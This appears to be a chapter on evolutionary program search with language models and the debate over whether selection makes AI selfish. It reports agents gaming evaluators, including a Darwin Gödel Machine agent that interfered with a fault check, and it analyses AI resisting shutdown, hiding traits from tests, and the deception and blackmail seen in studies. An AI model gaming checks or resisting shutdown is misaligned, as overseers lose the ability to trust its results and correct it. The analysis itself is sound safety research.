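A system like OpenEvolve combines islands, an archive, extra example programs and a rule for choosing parents. Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested which parts help in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026). They compared 30 search procedures with equal budgets on three mathematical tasks, each with four language models, and generated over 3.1 million programs. The baseline procedure asks the model for several edited versions of the best program so far, scores them, and repeats the process with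 the new best.

No procedure was reliably better than this baseline. The most promising one edited a randomly chosen past program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. In resampled comparisons, it had a 91% chance of beating the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Its p-value rose from 0.023 to 0.68 after correction for testing 30 procedures, so the advantage could easily be luck. The full OpenEvolve procedure came last, with a 3% chance of beating the baseline on that many combinations.

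The runs were short, at 160 to 1,600 programs, and the models were small or medium-sized. Islands and archives protect against early convergence, and that protection may matter more in a run of many thousands of programs. The baseline is itself a simple evolutionary algorithm, since it mutates programs and keeps the best. When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution from AlphaEvolve, so that the model edited the seed program every time, the results got worse. Together, the two studies support building on good programs, but they don't support the more elaborate ways of maintaining diversity, at least in short runs.

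Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the procedure during the run. They found that the ranking of runs at the halfway point predicted the final ranking well. They therefore started 12 runs with various procedures and cut them to five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. This used as much computation as five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five baseline runs. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require knowing in advance which procedure suits the problem.

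In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) asked whether an agent does better if it must have a reason for each experiment, as scientists usually do. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run it and explain any difference from the prediction. Its task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. One resulting algorithm distinguished real binding regions from shuffled DNA better than STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

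Smith then removed parts of this procedure in preregistered experiments. He ran each version ten times, with 15 scored attempts per run. For comparison, he generated programs independently and calculated the expected score of the best of 15. The scores below measure how well the algorithms separate real regions from controls, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score on practice data | Best program on held-out data |
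|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 |

On the practice data, the full procedure did worse than independent sampling and used more than seven times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. The agent's predictions didn't improve with experience. The minimal prompt did best on the practice data, but its advantage disappeared on the held-out data. In one run, the agent's held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, even as its practice score kept improving. The cause was selection on an imperfect measure, as with the fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing.

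Smith concludes that agents in such searches mostly sample what they learned in training, and that the results otherwise come from selection. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one language model and one biological problem. His agents revised a single line of work rather than a population, so the experiment is better evidence about written hypotheses than about evolution. It does show that researchers should compare an elaborate loop with independent samples before crediting the loop for the results.

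### Agents that run the search

In the systems above, the language model usually answers one prompt and stops. A coding agent can read files, run its program, look at the errors and try again before submitting. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a system in which such agents make the edits while a fixed island rule still chooses the parents. The paper compares Vesper with OpenEvolve on the circle task, using the same language model and 40 million tokens for each.

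OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 programs and reached 2.541. Vesper produced about 450, spent over three times as many tokens on each, and reached 2.636, slightly above AlphaEvolve. Producing fewer candidates and testing them more carefully therefore worked better here. Vesper's tokens cost more, but OpenEvolve still scored lower when Ishibashi and colleagues gave it an equal budget with its default model. The evidence is limited to one task and two runs per setting, and the two systems differ in several ways.

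*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent choose the parents too, from a database of all earlier ideas, programs and scores. The agent can look up the best program for each idea, as MAP-Elites would, or use any other rule. When it stalls or its working text grows too long, it writes down what it has learned and a fresh session takes over. A server outside the agent's reach scores the programs.

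One task was to reduce the number of steps a simulated processor needs. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 steps with $25 of model use, while OpenEvolve reached 1,174 with $118. AgentDiscover's programs would also have placed 1st in all five past programming contests used as tests. OpenEvolve's programs, with the same model and budget, would have placed between 1st and 37th. The comparison with human contestants is less informative than the one between the two systems, because the model's training data may have included solutions to past contests.

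Giving an agent control doesn't guarantee success. CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search, needed 1,148 steps on the processor task, while EvoX, which evolves its search rules within a fixed framework, needed 1,098. Most results for AgentDiscover come from single runs, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't analysed which strategies the agent used. They tested one addition more carefully, by continuing the same runs with and without advice from a second agent that had read the earlier sessions. Across 15 such pairs, the new session beat the previous best within two programs in 73% of cases with the advice and 33% without it.

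### Exploited evaluators and hack detectors

Language models find loopholes in evaluators, as random mutation does. If they can read the evaluator's code, they may find loopholes that random changes would take very long to hit. In Vesper's circle task, valid scores stay below 3, but some programs scored above 10¹⁰ by exploiting the scoring code. The search would repeatedly choose such a program as a parent, and its descendants would inherit the exploit.

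Ishibashi and colleagues added a reviewer, a second agent that reads each program's code after it is scored and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail the review can't become parents. The reviewer rejected about 8% of the programs written by the stronger of two language models in one setting and 17% in another. It rejected none from the weaker model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more monitoring, which is plausible but rests on two models and one task.

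The reviewer didn't improve the best valid score. In one setting, the stronger model reached 2.636 with or without it, provided impossible scores were discarded afterwards. Those scores were easy to identify because the exploits were so extreme, but an exploit that raised the total from 2.634 to 2.640 would have looked like a discovery. A reviewer can also miss exploits, and selection then favours the ones it misses, just as Ofria's screen favoured programs that behaved differently during the test.

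Engineers can repair known faults in an evaluator so that it stops rewarding invalid solutions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected such faults in several evaluators from earlier studies. After the correction, their own system's score on a signal-processing task fell from 0.926 to 0.795, although it still ranked first. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also had to tighten evaluators after programs exploited numerical approximations. Some evaluators can use exact arithmetic or a formal proof instead.

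Programs can fit the tests too closely without any loophole in the code, so a reviewer who looks for cheating could approve them. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost about 1,600 even though its score on the visible tests had risen.

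### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, applied evolution with language models to coding agents. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves the code around a language model, such as the model's instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and the order of its steps. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks.

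It starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. The outer program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The outer program tests the child on a few tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

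The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Suppose that the archive holds the starting agent, with a score of 20% and three children, an agent with 50% and four children, and a new agent with 40% and none. Their weights are 0.012, 0.100 and 0.269, so their probabilities are 3%, 26% and 71%. The new agent gets the most attention although it isn't the best, and even the starting agent can have more offspring.

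The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from software projects. An agent has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Zhang and colleagues used up to 200 of these tasks and ran the DGM for 80 steps, which took about two weeks. They also ran two reduced versions:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench Verified tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
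| Full DGM | 50% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39% |
| No archive; the newest agent is always the parent | 23% |

The archive made the larger difference. Without it, one bad edit can spoil all later agents, because the search can't return to an earlier agent. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage. Letting the agents edit themselves added another 11 points. The evidence for this gain is weaker, because a score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and results also vary between evolutionary runs.

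On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full set it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain more than two thirds as large. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not easier. A smaller gain on the full set is expected when a search picks the best of many agents on the same small test.

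The evolved changes were ordinary engineering improvements that let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace specific passages, keep a record of failed attempts, and generate several solutions before choosing one. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues used a different language model, which suggests that they weren't specific to one model.

People chose the starting agent, the language models, the tasks, the formula for selecting parents and the rule for entering the archive, and the agents couldn't change any of these. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The DGM thus edits its own tools but doesn't train its own language model or decide which agents reproduce, a distinction that matters in the 2026 dispute over uncontrolled evolution. Zhang and colleagues also report a case of specification gaming, in which an agent got a better score by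 interfering with the check for a fault instead of correcting the fault.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published shortly before the DGM, also edits its own code. Its best agent so far always makes the next change, whereas the DGM can branch from any agent in its archive.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025), chooses parents by estimating their promise from their descendants' results, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Suppose one agent scores 45% but its descendants solve only 30% of their tasks, while another scores 40% and its descendants solve 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) would favor the first if both had the same number of children, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor the second. Wang and colleagues report that their method produced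 better agents with less computation.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Zhaotian Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents as parents at once and lets them share what they have tried. An improvement from one branch can then reach another, which isn't possible in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), where each new agent has a single parent. Sharing serves some of the same purpose as crossover, but a language model combines the agents' experience instead of cutting and joining their code at random.

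Zhang and other colleagues extended the DGM in *Hyperagents* (2026). In the original, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve. A hyperagent's editable code includes that procedure, so evolution can change how agents look for improvements as well as how they solve tasks. The researchers still supply the tasks and the scores.

Many of the published gains of self-editing agents were measured on SWE-bench Verified, which has turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". A rise from 20% to 50% with the same language model is still too large to dismiss, because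 the original agent and the edited one faced the same faulty tests. Small differences between later agents are harder to trust, especially when the agents use different models or were tested on different selections of tasks.

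## The argument over selection and selfish AI, 2019 to 2025

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, a human-written program selects which agents reproduce. Selection also happens on a larger scale, as firms and governments build AI systems, copy the successful ones and retire the rest. Since 2019, AI researchers and philosophers have argued over whether this wider selection will make AI systems selfish.

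Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, see no reason to expect AI to have a survival instinct. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay for Scientific American, they define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but this ability doesn't supply the goal. Animals seek to survive because natural selection built that goal into the nervous systems of even the simplest species. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve the same instinct. As an example of intelligence without dominance, Zador and LeCun mention female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They expect AI to bring new weapons and lost jobs, but not robots that decide to take over.

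Their argument removes one reason to expect a survival instinct but does not rule out others. One reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that a capable agent might try to preserve itself because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Geoffrey Hinton defends this view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Another reply is that survival instincts do come from natural selection, but AI is still subject to it.

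### Lewontin's three conditions

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, he uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

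- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

The conditions don't mention genes, sex or death, so they can apply to products. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Browsers differ, and each release builds on the last. Users switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft later built Edge on the same technology.

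He thinks AI systems will meet the conditions just as easily. They will vary because companies, armies and private users want them for different jobs. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they retain much of the previous system by reusing architectures, data and training environments. Some systems will spread further than others as customers adopt them and competitors imitate them.

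This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but Lewontin's conditions imply only that some traits will become more common, not that selfishness will be among them. The six-bit strings in the OneMax example also meet them, and which strings spread depended on the fitness function.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that shows what else one needs to know. Hendrycks cites it as the formal basis for the three conditions. It reads

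w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i) + E(w_i · Δz_i).

Here z_i is the value of a trait in system i, w_i is the number of copies that system leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is Δz̄. The covariance, Cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. E is an average over all the systems, and Δz_i is the average trait value of system i's copies minus system i's own value.

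In a hypothetical example, the first two of four systems have a self-preserving trait, such as resisting shutdown. The value of z is 1 for those two and 0 for the others, so the trait's frequency starts at 0.5. Every copy is faithful, which makes the last term zero. The table shows two possible outcomes. A figure of 1.5 means three copies for every two systems of that type.

| Effect of the trait | Copies of the two carriers | Copies of the two others | Covariance | New frequency |
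|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces copying | 0 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Increases copying | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

Both rows contain four copies, so w̄ is 1 and the change in frequency equals the covariance. In the top row, the carriers leave one of the four copies, so the frequency falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In the bottom row, they leave three, so it rises to 0.75. Both populations meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

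The equation applies whatever the reason some systems leave more copies. The top row could describe a firm that scrapped one carrier after catching it resisting shutdown. The bottom row could describe computer viruses that outlast attempts to delete them, or equally a firm that copies systems in proportion to a score. Suppose the score is the number of tasks each system finishes in a day, and systems that ignore requests to stop finish more. The carriers finish 90 tasks each and the others 30. With four places to fill, each carrier gets 4 × 90/240 = 1.5 copies and each of the others gets 0.5. Resistance to shutdown spreads, although nobody at the firm asked for it, because it correlates with the score, just as a tall body did among Sims's falling creatures.

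The last term of the equation covers changes made during copying. Suppose engineers retrain every new copy in the bottom row, which removes the trait from one of the carriers' three copies. Two of the four systems in the next generation then have the trait, so its frequency stays at 0.5. Selection still favours the trait, but retraining cancels the effect. AI developers edit and retrain their systems all the time, while dog breeders have no comparable way to correct a puppy's genes.

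The question for Hendrycks and his critics is whether selfish AI systems would leave more copies than others, and whether people would correct those copies fast enough.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread

Hendrycks gives several reasons why selfish systems would leave more copies. Owners who set looser limits give their agents more options. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the two agents will usually act alike, but the rival's agent does better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. People are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one that has become essential to daily operations. Finally, owners have a reason to keep an agent that gathers money and influence, because it can do more for them.

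Hendrycks thinks competition will make it too hard for people to refuse to use such agents. He imagines a company that checks its AI's work carefully at first, relaxes after months without an error, and eventually gives it open-ended instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors. States face the same pressure. Commanders may accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons if they expect certain defeat without them.

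Hendrycks compares generations of AI to argue that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that self-preserving systems outcompeted others, since none of these systems spread by resisting shutdown.

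Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether that might protect people. Animals return favours, but an AI far more capable than humans would gain little from human help, and Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. These arguments assume that AI systems already propagate with some independence. While people still decide which systems to copy, systems that help people are more likely to be copied.

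### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that increase the propagation of its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. He also counts charming systems whose users grow attached to them and object to switching them off.

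Selfishness in this sense doesn't require self-preservation. A worker bee that stings an intruder and dies helps its relatives, which share much of its genetic information. In an appendix, Hendrycks therefore calls the bee an altruistic individual but a selfish carrier of information. By the same logic, an AI system could help its successors spread by letting people replace it.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers survival-like behaviour even in a system that has no goal of surviving. This makes his conclusion easier to support but less alarming. A bookkeeping program that replaces a clerk would count as selfish, though people don't fear that it will resist being uninstalled. To argue that selection could lead to catastrophe, Hendrycks needs the narrower claim that it will favour deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to shutdown. His arguments about weak limits and difficult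 shutdowns address that claim, but they are thought experiments, and showing that evolution tends to produce selfishness in the broad sense adds little to them.

### The proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks's first group of countermeasures concerns the objectives developers train a system on. He suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical views bargain and vote, so that no single view controls its actions. He warns that objectives alone can't remove deception, because a system may behave well only during testing.

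Other measures act inside the system. An artificial conscience is a separate module that examines possible actions and blocks harmful ones. Researchers can also inspect a neural network for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other networks. Hendrycks considers requiring systems to report their beliefs honestly, but thinks selection might then favour systems that deceive themselves.

His other proposals concern institutions. AI systems with different goals could band together against any that tries to dominate, an arrangement he calls an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the members colluded against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft and to cooperate to reduce competitive pressure. He advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, since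 rights would make it harder for people to control which systems spread.

He considers each of these measures flawed but hopes that several together will catch what each misses. In terms of the Price equation, a regulator who bans systems that resist shutdown makes the covariance more negative. Less competition also helps, because a developer who doesn't fear being overtaken is freer to discard a profitable but dangerous system.

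### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that natural selection is a matter of degree. He places each population in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Some populations are typical cases of natural selection and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but don't mutate. Empires grow and collapse at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense.

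Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with typical natural selection on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from competitors and shared research |
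| What determines reproduction | Survival and mating, without foresight | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

They consider the last row the most important. Even when variation is random, an intelligent selector changes which traits spread. Tierra and OneMax both rely on random changes to bits, but only Tierra, where nobody scored the programs, produced parasites.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes selection by people, to show that AI evolves, but relies on what blind selection has done in the wild to predict that AI will be selfish. The accusation is partly fair, since most of his animal examples come from the wild. But Hendrycks anticipates it in his appendix, where he says that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, so calling their choices artificial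 selection makes little difference. His reply is a claim about economics, which a change of terminology can't settle.

### Dogs and the control of reproduction

Biologists commonly call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and copying itself. This is the breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction.

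Dogs show what can happen in such a scenario. Breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and people usually kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. They belong in the row of the four-system example where the trait reduces copying.

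Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since some breeders deliberately produce aggressive dogs. An army that selects AI systems for how well they kill has full control of their reproduction, and the resulting weapons may be extremely dangerous to other people, but they need not be selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, his summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) argues that no government wants a weapon that turns on its makers. This is plausible, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's example of the commanders, who would also prefer a weapon they could control and deploy a less reliable one only because they expect to lose without it.

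Boudry also admits that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the self-preservation instinct from farm animals, which still kick and bleat in distress. This weakens his case less than it seems to, because those animals inherited the instinct from wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors, although language models learn from text written by people who want to live.

A greater weakness of the comparison is that dog breeders face little pressure to keep a dangerous animal. A breeder who culls an aggressive dog doesn't lose the whole market to a rival who keeps one. The analogy shows that people can select against selfishness, but not that they would do so under heavy competition.

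### Airlines and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich draw that evidence from two dangerous technologies, one of which is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, regulation, and passengers who avoid unsafe airlines. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the investigation revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also cites aviation. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and uses this to argue for regulating AI in a similar way.

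Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting accidents and waste, although some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. In his summary, Boudry attributes that safety record mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to very strict rules.

The two cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition makes it safer, because in both industries governments imposed strict rules and accidents were hard to hide. An airline that neglects safety may lose an aircraft, and its customers will hear about it, whereas a company whose AI system misleads users without their noticing may gain customers for years. Buyers can select only for the safety they can observe, and an AI system may also harm people who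 never bought it.

Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two differences of this kind. Engineers know the main ways in which a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, and can design rules around them. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of. They reply that wide use will also bring many kinds of testing and regulation, and they see no reason why such use would favour selfishness in particular.

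The other difference is that engineers understand how aircraft and reactors work, but not how a large neural network reaches its results. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes AI harder to control, but add that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA and still got the animals they wanted. In a 2026 exchange in the journal PNAS, Boudry's critics argued that people will be able to judge AI only by its outward behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk.

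Breeding without understanding has gone wrong, however. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene was reactivated. The breeders wanted edible potatoes and controlled which plants reproduced, but they could select only on traits they could see. Opacity makes it easier for a harmful trait to spread along with a useful one, as in the example of the firm that counted finished tasks, but it doesn't make selection blind the way natural selection is.

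### Can a system hide the trait?

Boudry and Friederich consider a stronger version of this problem, in which an intelligent system works out that people are selecting against selfishness and conceals its own. They answer, first, that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to explain. Second, for selection to produce the selfishness, the deception would have to continue over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers responding effectively. They know of no good reason to expect this. A single system that deceives everyone and seizes power might be catastrophic, but it wouldn't be a product of natural selection.

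The first answer works against a system that hides its aims deliberately, but not against concealment that arises by selection. Ofria's programs, for example, evolved to stop copying themselves during his test, though they had no knowledge of it. Hendrycks makes a similar point with Volkswagen. Regulators meant to reward clean cars but rewarded cars that passed official tests, and Volkswagen's cars had software that reduced emissions during those tests.

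Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems resist shutdown, and that 90 of them also do so during a test, while the other 10 happen to behave well in it. If the developers discard the 90, the share of systems that resist shutdown falls from 10% to about 1%. But the test can't detect the 10 that remain, so repeating it would not remove them.

The frequency of carriers then depends on whether resisting shutdown has any advantage outside the test. If it has none, the frequency stays near 1%, apart from random variation. If the hidden carriers leave 1.5 copies for every copy the others leave, perhaps because they finish more tasks, the ratio of carriers to others grows by half in each generation. It starts at 10 to 900 and reaches about one to one after 11 generations.

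This supports part of Boudry and Friederich's second answer. A flawed test doesn't make a hidden trait spread unless something else rewards the trait. The developers also have 11 generations to notice. Ofria noticed because he also measured replication rates outside the test. If each generation is a new commercial model, 11 generations would take years. But the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in about two weeks, so a lineage in such a system could pass through 11 generations in days.

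Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich call an advanced system selfish if its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Ofria's programs gave no sign of having such a goal. Hendrycks's argument requires only behaviour that helps a system spread, so Ofria's experiment supports his view of how selection can defeat a test.

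### If people lose control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, in one case, natural selection could favour AI systems that resist shutdown and pursue power. This could happen if the systems began to copy themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. The two philosophers call this "going feral", the term biologists use when a domestic animal escapes and controls its own reproduction again. This is the ecosystem scenario, in which whatever persists and spreads becomes more common. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines the military building a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more robots.

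They don't think every loss of human control would lead there. An advanced AI that designed its own successors would choose their features with foresight, as a breeder does, so its evolution wouldn't be blind. That reply shows only that the process would differ from evolution in the wild. The AI would give its successors whatever traits it preferred, and people would no longer make that choice.

Tierra is a small example of an ecosystem scenario. It produced social programs as well as parasites, so its results were more mixed than either side implies. But all of these programs were far too simple to have goals, and they provide little evidence about what selection would do to agents that can plan.

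### Drexler on what training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler reaches similar conclusions from how developers train AI. In *The Resource Frame*, a January 2026 revision of his essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data. Training keeps parameter values that reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep architectures and procedures that produce useful systems. A whole system does not have to survive at any stage to pass anything on.

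Every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. An animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations, whereas a poor set of parameters halfway through training still contributes, because gradient descent uses its errors to adjust the parameters. Developers can also stop an AI system, store it and restart it, or run many copies that share what they learn. A single product may combine dozens of models that each run briefly for one task. Drexler concludes that capable systems will by default respond to requests rather than pursue their own continued existence.

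The argument explains why training doesn't need to produce a survival instinct, but training can still produce survival-like behaviour when survival isn't part of the objective. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent on long tasks, and it earns no reward if someone interrupts it. Parameters that make it avoid interruption will then lead to more reward, so training will favour them. Here too selection acts on parameters, but the resulting system resists being stopped. Some recent methods also select whole agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an agent in its archive only if the agent can still edit code, which it needs to do to produce offspring.

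Drexler allows for such cases by distinguishing a foundational drive, around which evolution organised everything else in an animal, from "contingent agency", which arises from particular choices about training and design. Reinforcement learning can produce contingent agency, and so can learning from human text, since language models learn to imitate people who value their lives and seek power. He expects contingent behaviour to be easier to change because it depends on context. This is reasonable, though his essay gives no measurements to support it.

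He also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because people who think that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous must prove a universal claim, while he needs only to show that some safe designs exist. That is a good answer to the universal claim, but Hendrycks doesn't make it. Hendrycks accepts that some developers may build safe systems, and argues that less scrupulous competitors will build others that spread further. To answer him, one would have to show that the safe designs can also compete.

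Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, and thinks it selects for systems that please people. This worries him, as it does Hendrycks, who warns that a system can spread by only appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Drexler's example is social media, where companies selected algorithms for holding people's attention and got addiction and polarisation as well. The companies kept these algorithms, which had no drive to survive and could have been replaced at any time, because they scored well on the measure the companies had chosen.

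## Tests of self-preserving behaviour in AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks, Boudry and Drexler base their predictions about selection mainly on biology, economics and the way developers train AI. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which language models can prevent their own shutdown or, in a simulated world, their own death. Some models do so under some conditions, and researchers disagree about why.

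Engineers trained the models in these experiments mainly by gradient descent and used no evolutionary algorithm, so the results bear only indirectly on evolutionary algorithms. They are still relevant because systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve code around models of this kind. If the model already has a self-preserving tendency, the system can show that tendency without having evolved it.

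### Four possible causes

Survival-like behaviour can arise in at least four ways, and several may operate at once.

| Cause | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for persistence | Programs in Tierra that resist parasites leave more copies | The behaviour becomes more common over generations, and doesn't if selection is random |
| Selection for a score that brings the trait along | Agents that ignore requests to stop finish more tasks | The behaviour spreads only while it goes together with a high score |
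| Reasoning that survival serves another goal | An agent avoids shutdown in order to finish its task | The behaviour stops when survival no longer helps with the goal |
| Imitation of human text | A model continues a story about a threatened robot | The behaviour depends on how much the situation resembles such stories |

Selection takes generations, or many rounds of training, to produce self-preserving behaviour, but reasoning or imitation can produce it in a single run of a model that nobody selected for survival. Testing one finished model therefore can't show that selection caused the behaviour.

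Séb Krier, an AI safety researcher, is among those who attribute self-preserving behaviour in AI systems to imitation. He argues that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, uses this to explain most of the apparent deception and blackmail in language models. He says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their tendency to deceive. Even if he is right about the cause, the behaviour may be dangerous, because an agent with access to real files can delete them while acting out a story.

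### Survival as a means to another goal

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that rational agents would tend to preserve themselves because this makes them more likely to achieve their goals. Hinton defends this argument from instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), adds that even agents that don't value survival for its own sake would often have this reason to survive.

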